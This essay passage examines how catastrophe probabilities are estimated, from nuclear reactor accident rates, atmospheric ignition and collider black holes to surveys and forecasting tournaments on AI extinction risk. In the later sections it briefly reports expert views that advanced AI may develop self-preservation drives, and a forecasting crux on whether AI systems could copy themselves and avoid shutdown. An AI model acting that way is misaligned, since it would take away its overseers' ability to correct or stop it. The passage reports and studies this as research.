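- Fukushima Daiichi 1, 2 and 3 in Japan (2011)

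That is about one in 1,900 reactor-years. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one in 3,704 in *How safe is nuclear power?*. They had to use lists compiled by a newspaper and an energy researcher, because the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no list of nuclear accidents.

Rasmussen's estimate can be tested against this record. At one in 20,000, the expected number of accidents in 15,247 reactor-years is 0.76. If accidents are independent and the rate is constant, the number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k accidents is e^(−m) × m^k / k!, where m is the expected number. Adding up the probabilities for eight or more gives about 1.4 in a million. The result depends heavily on which accidents count:

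| Accidents counted | Number | Expected at 1 in 20,000 | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raju's full list | 8 | 0.76 | 1 in 700,000 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 0.76 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima only | 3 | 0.76 | 1 in 24 |
| American light-water reactors only | 1 | 0.19 | 1 in 6 |

The last row uses Siu and colleagues' figure of about 3,840 American reactor-years. On that evidence, Rasmussen could have been right about the reactors he studied. For the whole world, one in 20,000 looks much too low, though one in 2,000 fits Raju's list almost exactly. The Lewis group was therefore right to worry more about the width of the error bars than the central figure.

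The record also qualifies Weinberg's first objection, because operating experience can refute a rate of one in ten million even though it can't confirm one. At that rate, the chance of even one accident by 2012 would have been about 1 in 650.

### The case for the calculations

Siu and colleagues object that a worldwide count treats all reactors as interchangeable. The reactors at Saint-Laurent were gas-cooled, and Chernobyl had a design that American companies never sold. Even among American boiling water reactors, the calculated rates of core damage differ by a factor of about 20. The count also depends on the definition of "core damage", which can begin well before any fuel melts. The accidents on Raju's list range from the melting of 50 kilograms of fuel at Saint-Laurent to the destruction of a reactor at Chernobyl.

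The three meltdowns at Fukushima also had one cause. Raju counts them separately because all three reactors contributed to the total operating time, which is reasonable for calculating an average rate. But counting them separately is wrong for the Poisson test, which assumes that accidents are independent. It is the same mistake as multiplying the failure probabilities of two generators in one basement.

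Another defence is that reactors have become safer. Engineers changed American plants after Three Mile Island and again after Fukushima. Siu and colleagues calculate that the chance of core damage somewhere in the United States fell from about 1 per cent a year in the mid-1990s to about 0.5 per cent by 2016. But they attribute the fall partly to better models, so the decline doesn't measure how much safer the plants became. Rose and Sweeting looked for a learning effect in the accident record and found little or none, depending on which list of accidents they used.

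Raju mainly disputes the much lower figures that manufacturers give for new designs, such as one in 1.4 million reactor-years for the French company Areva's EPR. He finds these almost impossible to reconcile with the record, even if safety has improved steadily. However, he assumes that accident rates have fallen by at most a factor of 50 since the earliest reactors. The EPR figure is more than 700 times lower than the average in his data, so his result depends heavily on this assumption. It is strong evidence against such a low rate for existing reactors, but weaker evidence about a new design. The manufacturer's figure has no direct support either, since confirming it with 95 per cent confidence would take about four million reactor-years without an accident.

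Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?*, found that the calculated core damage rates for 11 Japanese reactors were on average about a tenth of those for American reactors of the same generation and broadly similar design. Safety equipment added after Fukushima could not explain the whole gap. The researchers suspect differences in failure data and modelling choices, and warn against treating a low calculated rate as a direct measure of safety. The comparison covers only accidents that start inside the plant, so it excludes those caused by tsunamis.

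Siu and colleagues answer the critics partly by denying that risk assessments predict anything. They compare the assessments to the odds for a pair of dice, which don't predict the next roll. Risk assessments don't predict any single accident either, but a stated accident rate does imply how many accidents to expect over many reactor-years. People can compare that number with what happens, just as they can check the odds for dice by rolling them a thousand times.

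### Finding the weak points

The best argument for risk assessment is that it can reveal weaknesses in a design even if its estimate of the total risk is wrong. Rasmussen's team found that the largest contributor to the risk of a meltdown in the pressurised water reactor they studied was a problem with a check valve, which is supposed to let water flow in only one direction. The affected plants had dealt with the problem by the time of the Lewis review. The study also showed that a break in a small pipe could matter more than the large break that designers had concentrated on.

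Comparisons of this kind can be sound despite errors that would make the total unreliable. In the invented example, moving one generator out of the basement removes the threat from the flood whether floods come every 1,000 years or every 100,000. The NRC often uses the method this way, calculating how much a proposed change would raise or lower the rate of core damage. Many uncertainties affect the estimates with and without the change equally, so they largely cancel out. The comparison can still mislead if the change affects a route to core damage that the analysis omitted.

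### What the accidents made answerable

If the eight accidents on Raju's list had been independent, we could say with 90 per cent confidence that the average rate is between about one accident per 1,100 reactor-years and one per 3,800. The Fukushima accidents were linked, so the true range is wider. It is still far narrower than the range of guesses in the 1960s, so part of Weinberg's question now has an empirical answer.

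In *Science and Its Limits*, Weinberg wrote that "time, so to speak, annihilates uncertainty" about accident rates, but that holds only if the reactors stay much the same over time. Engineers rebuild and retrain after each disaster, and the more they improve the reactors, the less we can infer from the old record about the ones now running.

Near misses provide evidence while doing less harm than meltdowns. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis proposed that an independent body investigate minor reactor incidents, as one already did for aircraft accidents. The NRC has a programme that estimates how close each incident came to damaging the core. These incidents are common enough to count, but the estimated chance that one would lead to a meltdown still comes from an event tree.

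The very worst accidents are still too rare for anyone to measure their rate from the record. Rasmussen's team estimated that an accident that killed about 3,300 people soon afterwards and caused many later cancers would happen once in a billion reactor-years. Even if the true rate were a thousand times higher, the expected number of such accidents by 2012 would have been only 0.015.

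## Catastrophes that physics could rule out or bound

Physicists have answered some questions about catastrophes that have never happened, even though there are no past cases to count. One such question came up in 1942, when a small group at Berkeley was discussing how to build an atomic bomb. Edward Teller, a physicist in the group, pointed out that air is mostly nitrogen and that nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. A bomb might heat the air enough to start this reaction, and the energy released might ignite the surrounding air, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

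### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to discuss the danger with his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe did the calculations and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a fuller calculation in a secret report in 1946, a year after the first bomb test. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain its reasoning in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. Burning can spread through the air only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot air loses it. Electrons in the hot air give off X-rays, which carry energy away because the atmosphere is transparent to them.

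Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The three physicists assumed that two nuclei would react whenever they overcame their electrical repulsion and touched, which probably overstated the danger. Even so, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature they considered. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell to only about 1.6 at the highest temperatures, around 120 billion degrees, according to Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*.

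That is a small margin for a calculation with an unmeasured input, but no bomb could heat the air nearly that much. Bethe (1946) estimated in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the surrounding air would reach only about a million degrees, because a bomb also has to heat its own casing and other inert parts. At that temperature, nitrogen nuclei rarely get close enough to fuse.

Bethe also cited the stars, whose centres are at about 20 million degrees and contain the same elements as air and water. If those elements could react explosively at such temperatures, the stars would have used them up. He treated this only as supporting evidence, because the temperatures inside stars also come from theory.

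Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had asked for more work, because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. In the early 1950s, the government built an accelerator at Oak Ridge, partly to measure these fusion reactions. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the measurements showed that fusion was less likely than Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had assumed in 1946. The question was therefore scientific by Weinberg's test, because feasible research could settle it.

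### Compton's "three in a million"

The best-known number from this episode comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, not from the calculation itself. Buck reported a conversation with Compton and wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, but "calculation proved the figures slightly less" (quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

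The physicist Adrian Kent looked for the source of this figure. Kent (2003) reports in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the Los Alamos paper contains no probability of catastrophe and no result from which one could be derived. Bethe wrote in 1976 that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, but in 2000 he told Kent, through a colleague, that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". Kent thinks Compton probably did state the figure, since he apparently never corrected Buck.

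Bethe held that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". This describes the calculation's result better than Compton's figure does. But ignition is impossible only if the calculation is right, and one can reasonably assign some probability to an error.

### Colliders and cosmic rays

In 1999 newspapers asked whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a new machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory, could destroy the planet. It would smash gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. One fear was that the collisions would create a black hole. A second was that empty space is not in its most stable state, and that a violent collision could start a transition that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. A third was that they would produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing "strange" quarks, which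 might convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth.

Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to review these fears. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues made much use of cosmic rays in their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and they have been colliding with one another and with ordinary matter for billions of years. About 10^47 comparable collisions have taken place in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. None of them destroyed space as we know it. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years, so the chance that it would do so is at most about:

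2 × 10^11 / 10^47 = 2 × 10^−36

This calculation needs no theory of how space might decay. It requires only that the natural collisions be similar enough to the artificial ones.

That is harder to establish for strangelets. The Moon has survived about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei on its surface. But a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so any strangelet it produced would fly off at high speed and might break up before doing any harm. Collider beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest.

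A panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into newly forming stars and make them explode, but astronomers see only a few such explosions per galaxy in a thousand years. Even this argument fails if strangelets decay before they reach a star but last long enough to do damage on Earth.

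Jaffe and colleagues accepted that sufficiently odd assumptions could defeat either argument. They relied mainly on theory. A dangerous strangelet would have to be stable enough as a very small lump, carry a negative charge, and form in a hot collision that is more likely to tear it apart. They thought each of these conditions was unlikely.

### Kent's criticism of the bounds

Kent objected to how the physicists had described their results. Counting harmless natural collisions gives an upper limit on the risk, and the true risk may be far lower or zero. But someone who relies on the limit alone has to ask whether a risk that high would be acceptable.

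The CERN panel's main upper limit on the chance that RHIC would destroy the Earth was 2 in 100 million over ten years. With six billion people then alive, that limit allows an expected 120 deaths. Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The panel had also written that, given this limit, RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, although the limit allows an expected total of one destroyed Earth over that time.

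The first version of the Brookhaven review had a similar fault. It said a limit of about 1 in 10,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent complained, the reviewers removed the phrase and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent believed that the American government had by then approved the experiment, based partly on the original version.

Kent proposed a much stricter standard. British rules for nuclear waste aimed to keep the chance of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million a year. Scaling that limit to the death of the whole human population gives about 10^−15 a year, before counting future generations. Physicists have no special authority over whether this is the right standard. Kent did not assess the theoretical arguments against strangelets, though, so his paper doesn't show that RHIC was dangerous.

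### Black holes at CERN

The safety argument for CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) changed several times during planning and construction. Johnson (2017), a law professor, traces the changes in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, theorists showed that the LHC might make them if space has extra dimensions. A 2003 CERN study concluded that such black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process that nobody had observed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory of Hawking radiation questioned it.

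Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano then asked what would happen if black holes did not evaporate. In some versions of the theory, the black holes would grow so slowly that the Earth would reach its natural end first. In the others, cosmic rays would already have made black holes inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are extremely dense, and those black holes would have destroyed the stars long ago. Astronomers still observe such stars. The LHC Safety Assessment Group's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) concluded from arguments of this kind that the collisions were safe.

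This was better than the earlier arguments because it did not stand or fall with one untested theory.

### How often large asteroids strike

Asteroids are a simpler case, because scientists have recorded thousands of small impacts. They work out how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises, and extend the curve to larger impacts that nobody has seen (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*).

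Suppose, using invented figures, that a 10-metre object arrives once in ten years and that objects ten times wider arrive a hundredth as often. An object 10 kilometres wide is three such steps away, so it should arrive a million times less often, or once in 10 million years. But if each step reduces the frequency by a factor of 200 instead of 100, the answer is once in 80 million years. A small error in the slope of the curve therefore makes a large difference to the estimate for the largest objects.

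Published estimates differ by about that much. Kent cites one in 100 million a year for a 10-kilometre asteroid. A 2008 paper on risk assessment, discussed below, cites a later estimate of about one in a billion a year for a large impact, though the two estimates may not refer to asteroids of the same size. Scientists can reduce the uncertainty by collecting more data. They can also track individual asteroids and use the law of gravity to calculate whether one will hit.

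The chance that an impact would kill everyone is less certain, and Kent allows another factor of ten for it. It depends partly on how survivors would behave. If people learn to deflect asteroids, the chance of an impact will depend on them too. Narayanan and Kapoor say the method succeeds because it deals with a purely physical system, and argue that it does not carry over to AI.

Some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed treating a collider as acceptable if it were less likely than an asteroid to end humanity. Kent objected that, although everyone alive will die of something, that does not excuse an industry that kills 10,000 people a year without their consent.

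### When the safety argument is wrong

All these results depend on somebody's reasoning being correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) showed in *Probing the Improbable* how to take this into account. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The total risk is the risk if the argument is sound times the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if it is unsound times the chance that it is unsound. A safety report calculates only the risk if the argument is sound, P(X | A).

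Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is therefore about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

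An error rate of one in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Serious physicists also make such errors. In 1954, the Los Alamos designers of the Castle Bravo bomb predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15 because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

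The weak point is the risk if the argument is flawed. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that no model can be used to estimate the chance that it is itself wrong, or what the risk would be in that case. Ord and colleagues concede that "we really have very little idea" of this second number for the LHC. The answer depends heavily on it, even if we keep everything else in the example the same:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
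|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

So the formula gives a good reason not to take the figure of one in a billion at face value, but it can't establish what to believe instead, because if an input is a guess, the result is too.

But the guess need not be arbitrary. A flaw in a safety argument does not by itself make the catastrophe likely. If the LHC's safety argument had failed, the Earth would have been in danger only if the machine could make black holes that grew quickly and did not evaporate. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to put the chance of disaster below 0.15 per cent without a substantial argument. These conditions look like the start of such an argument, though nobody knows how likely they are.

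Their main example of a flawed argument is the early safety case for RHIC, which treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. In 2005, five years after RHIC started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however dangerous the universe is. They corrected the argument using data on when planets form. The result was also reassuring, since the new limit on the risk, one in a trillion a year, was much lower than the CERN panel's.

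The size of the margin also matters. An error as large as the one at Castle Bravo could have wiped out a safety factor of 1.6, but it would not have changed the conclusion that a bomb leaves the air about 100,000 times too cool to reach that point.

A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If one argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed and another has a one in 100 chance, the chance that both are flawed is only one in 100,000. But Kent warned that the theoretical and cosmic-ray arguments about strangelets share some assumptions, so one mistake could undermine both. Multiplying their chances of failure would then understate the risk that both are wrong.

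### Who checked the reasoning

The people who judged the atomic bomb safe were also building it, and their report stayed secret until 1979, so outsiders could not check it. The later measurements were more independent in one respect, because Alexander Zucker, who made many of them at Oak Ridge, had less reason to hope for a particular answer. He recalled that for security reasons nobody told him directly why the measurements were wanted.

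CERN had an obvious interest in the LHC. According to Johnson, all five members of its safety group came from the laboratory's own theory division. One of them was Mangano, whose paper with Giddings was the basis of the group's report, and Giddings was expecting a visiting position at CERN. John Ellis, who also worked on the safety review, later called such reviews a "foregone conclusion", meaning that the cosmic-ray argument had already settled the matter. The phrase was still a poor way to describe a safety review, particularly because the argument about black holes had changed so often while the conclusion stayed the same.

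The wording also grew stronger as it moved up the organisation. Giddings and Mangano had found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The safety group wrote of "no conceivable danger", and a CERN committee then described the group's report as proof.

Disinterested experts are hard to find in this field. CERN has said that half the world's particle physicists come there to do research, and Kent himself thanked CERN for financial support. He wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to join the debate well before the experiment began, and wanted people to agree in advance on how much risk was acceptable. Publication partly made up for the shortage of such experts. Kent could find the fault in the Brookhaven review because the reviewers had shown their calculations.

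### What made these questions answerable

Bethe could assess the danger from the atomic bomb mostly with tested theory, because the energies involved were lower than those physicists already used in the laboratory. Physicists could rely less on existing theory for the LHC, which CERN built partly to discover new physics. Its safety case relied more on evidence from nature, where cosmic rays had already caused similar collisions an enormous number of times. Asteroid estimates use both a record of past impacts and a good theory of how objects move.

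Physicists could do the calculations without predicting human behaviour. A published safety report changes how people design and run reactors, but it has no effect on how a nitrogen nucleus reacts. People decided which bombs to build, but physicists could work out the danger from any particular design. Bethe insisted that they do so again before anyone tested a more powerful bomb.

Physicists disagree as widely as anyone when they lack these advantages. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025) reports a survey of experts about whether empty space could collapse into a more stable state. Assuming such a collapse is possible, the experts estimated how likely it is that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably cause one. Their answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Some argued that no such collapse had happened in the long history of the universe, but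 that is evidence only about conditions that nature has already produced.

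## How AI extinction probabilities are produced and how far they differ

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction differ widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01 per cent, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. These are personal statements, while other figures come from surveys of AI researchers and from forecasting tournaments. Surveys and tournaments require very different amounts of work from participants.

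### Personal statements

People who give a probability of AI extinction in an interview or a post choose the outcome, date and conditions it refers to, and often leave some of these out. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three recent examples. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50 per cent without a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 per cent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

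It isn't clear which of them is most worried. A constant risk of 10 per cent per decade compounds to about 54 per cent by 2100, so Hubinger may be no more optimistic than Irving. The risk probably isn't constant, though, since it could be concentrated in the years when AI first overtakes people. Nobody can turn Williams's figure into an overall probability without knowing how likely he thinks regulation is and how much he thinks it would help.

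The numbers also lose detail when other people repeat them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* introduces its list of estimates with a survey result about extinction, and the list includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at 20 per cent and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10 to 25 per cent. But neither man mentions extinction in the statements quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Bengio spoke of a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", and Amodei of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that millions of people discovered in September 2026 that AI researchers routinely estimate such odds.

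### Asking thousands of researchers

In a survey, respondents at least all see the same wording. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, invited everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered $50 for taking part. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15 per cent) replied. They spent about 15 minutes on the whole survey. AI Impacts did not ask them to read anything first or discuss their answers, and they faced no penalty for being wrong.

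Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the results. Each respondent saw one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

| Cause and time limit in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
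| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. Depending on the question, between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent.

The answers to the two questions are hard to reconcile. If humans go extinct because they can't control advanced AI, then AI advances have caused their extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances. Yet respondents gave it higher probabilities in both 2022 and 2023. They were assigned to the questions at random, and the 2023 gap between the means is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Naming a mechanism may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

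The median also seems only loosely connected to the respondents' other beliefs. In 2022, respondents gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In 2023, that date moved up to 2047, but the median for extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5 per cent.

### Who answers the surveys

Critics of the survey suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts responds in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it. Only about 10 per cent of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among people who had given the subject little or no thought, the median estimate was also 5 per cent.

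That last result is good evidence that activists did not produce the median, though it also means that many answers came from people who had hardly considered the question. It doesn't rule out a milder bias. Suppose researchers who would give at least 10 per cent on the hundred-year question were twice as likely to reply as the rest. They made up 41 per cent of respondents, but would then be only about 26 per cent of all researchers, which is a large correction but still leaves many worried researchers.

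AI Impacts concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5 per cent is for literal extinction, which is a more serious weakness. Some respondents wrote about other outcomes, and the group thinks extinction may make up only a small share. Newspapers and campaigners who report a 5 per cent chance of extinction are therefore reporting something the survey did not measure.

Selection can have a much larger effect when people choose to attend an event about the subject. In March 2026 researchers put nearly the same question to the audience at a public event at Harvard before it began, and the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference from the AI researchers' answers partly to self-selection, but the organisers had also changed the wording, and AI had advanced a great deal since 2023.

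*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and reported an answer of about 10 per cent. The models were trained on human writing, including a lot about this risk, so their answer is hardly independent evidence.

### Tools or agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey in which 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students rated statements about AI. They were about 10 per cent of the 1,090 people Field contacted. Their answers formed two clusters. Respondents in one saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off, and tended to think catastrophic risks were overstated. Those in the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation, and wanted more caution.

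The least worried respondents also knew the least about ideas from AI safety research. Across the whole sample, 63 per cent had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that explaining such concepts should come first in any effort to communicate the risk.

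The correlation doesn't show that knowledge causes worry, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from a fellowship programme that Field belonged to. The two camps were also less separate than the clusters suggest. Although 43 per cent of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

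### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for much more effort. From June to October 2022, 169 people made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on questions whose answers are now known. The others were experts on particular dangers or on existential risk in general.

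Participants first made forecasts alone. Next, they worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in teams that mixed the two. Finally, they read another team's reasoning. They could revise their forecasts at each stage and had to explain them in writing.

The organisers offered cash prizes for accuracy. For short-term questions they could use a scoring rule, a formula that grades probability forecasts once the outcomes are known. This doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the prize. For distant outcomes, the organisers instead rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say, which gives them a reason to think carefully about each other's views, but not necessarily about the danger.

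The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent. A quarter of them gave 0.25 per cent or less, and a quarter gave 12 per cent or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent. The two groups' medians therefore differed by a factor of about eight, while the AI experts' upper and lower quartiles differed by a factor of 48. The sample of AI experts was small, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) cite a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.49 to 10 per cent for its median.

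The organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to agree. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Extinction Tournament*, the groups still disagreed, and few people changed their minds.

### Sceptics and worried experts

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with people chosen because they disagreed. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with eleven experts who were worried about AI. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the worried experts 31. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports their estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe, a somewhat wider category than extinction, by 2100. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

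Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their disagreement. Both groups also gave about a 90 per cent chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. But the worried group expected 2045 to be the year when AI replaced humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected 2450.

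The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried experts gave more weight to arguments with several steps, and started from what happened to other species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Neither starting point is obviously right, and the choice between them affects the answer more than any fact the groups discussed.

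They also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would arrive by 2030 and change people's minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. Participants expected the answer to a top crux to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups.

A consistent person's present estimate equals the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Suppose a sceptic at 0.12 per cent would move to 5 per cent if testers found these abilities. The sceptic must then think such a finding at most 2.4 per cent likely (0.12 divided by 5), because otherwise their present estimate would be higher. The finding could still change the sceptic's mind a great deal.

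The two groups were much closer on a broader question, which was whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance at 30 per cent and the worried experts at 40 per cent. This question changed both the outcome and the time horizon, so it is unclear how much each change narrowed the gap.

None of these medians represents experts in general. The effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended the worried participants.

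### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
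| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters were wrong about how fast AI would improve, but this is only a weak reason to discount their low extinction estimates, because someone can expect rapid improvement without expecting it to kill everyone. They also did as well as the experts across all 38 questions, which included subjects such as renewable energy, where both groups expected too much progress.

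The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of extinction risk, either for AI or for the other dangers. The comparison used few questions, only some of them about AI, so it doesn't prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant to judging extinction risk. But nobody can use the tournament's results so far to decide whose estimate to trust.

### The expert panel in 2026

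The institute now runs a standing panel of computer scientists, economists and other experts, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), panelists complete a monthly survey, which takes a median of 44 minutes, and explain their forecasts in writing.

The newest figures on catastrophe come from a survey in May and June 2026, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes. It asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes more than 10 per cent of the people alive to die within five years. Experts gave separate estimates for a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Their medians were:

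| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In 2022, using the same definition, the tournament's AI experts gave a probability of 12 per cent by 2100 and its superforecasters gave 2.13 per cent, according to a summary by Rose Hadshar and the institute. So expert opinion has not clearly become more pessimistic, although the panel's members differ from the tournament's and the tournament did not specify how fast AI would progress.

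The 2026 report gives no figure for extinction. In the tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction was a quarter of their median for catastrophe. If that ratio still held, the report's medians for catastrophe would imply an extinction probability by 2100 of about 0.5 per cent with slow progress and 2.5 per cent with rapid progress. These estimates are rough because the ratio was closer to a sixth among superforecasters and may have changed since.

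Experts who gave high estimates and those who gave low ones agreed that faster AI progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

### What changes the answer

The definition of the outcome can matter more than the choice of expert. The same panel gave a 62 per cent chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, but only a 1 to 5 per cent chance that it would kill a tenth of humanity by then. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10 per cent chance of "catastrophic" outcomes within five years. They presumably had much smaller disasters in mind than the death of a tenth of humanity, since otherwise they would have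 been more than ten times as pessimistic as the panel on each of those risks.

The panel's estimate of the risk by 2100 is 25 times its estimate for 2030 if progress is slow, and 10 times if it is rapid. But in the AI Impacts survey, removing the hundred-year limit made hardly any difference. Either the researchers thought almost all the danger would come within a hundred years, or they paid little attention to the time limit.

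The required answer format has had the largest effect on estimates. In a survey that accompanied the tournament, college graduates gave a median probability of 2 per cent for human extinction from AI by 2100. The researchers then gave a second survey that mentioned some rare events, such as being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000), and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower.

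AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents made this kind of error. A researcher who means one in a million and wants to type a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who had thought more about the subject also gave somewhat higher numbers. This is a fair defence of the researchers, who are used to probabilities, but members of the public seem to have had no stable number in mind. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that Americans gave a median of about 15 per cent for the same outcome and date, although their most common answer was about 1 per cent.

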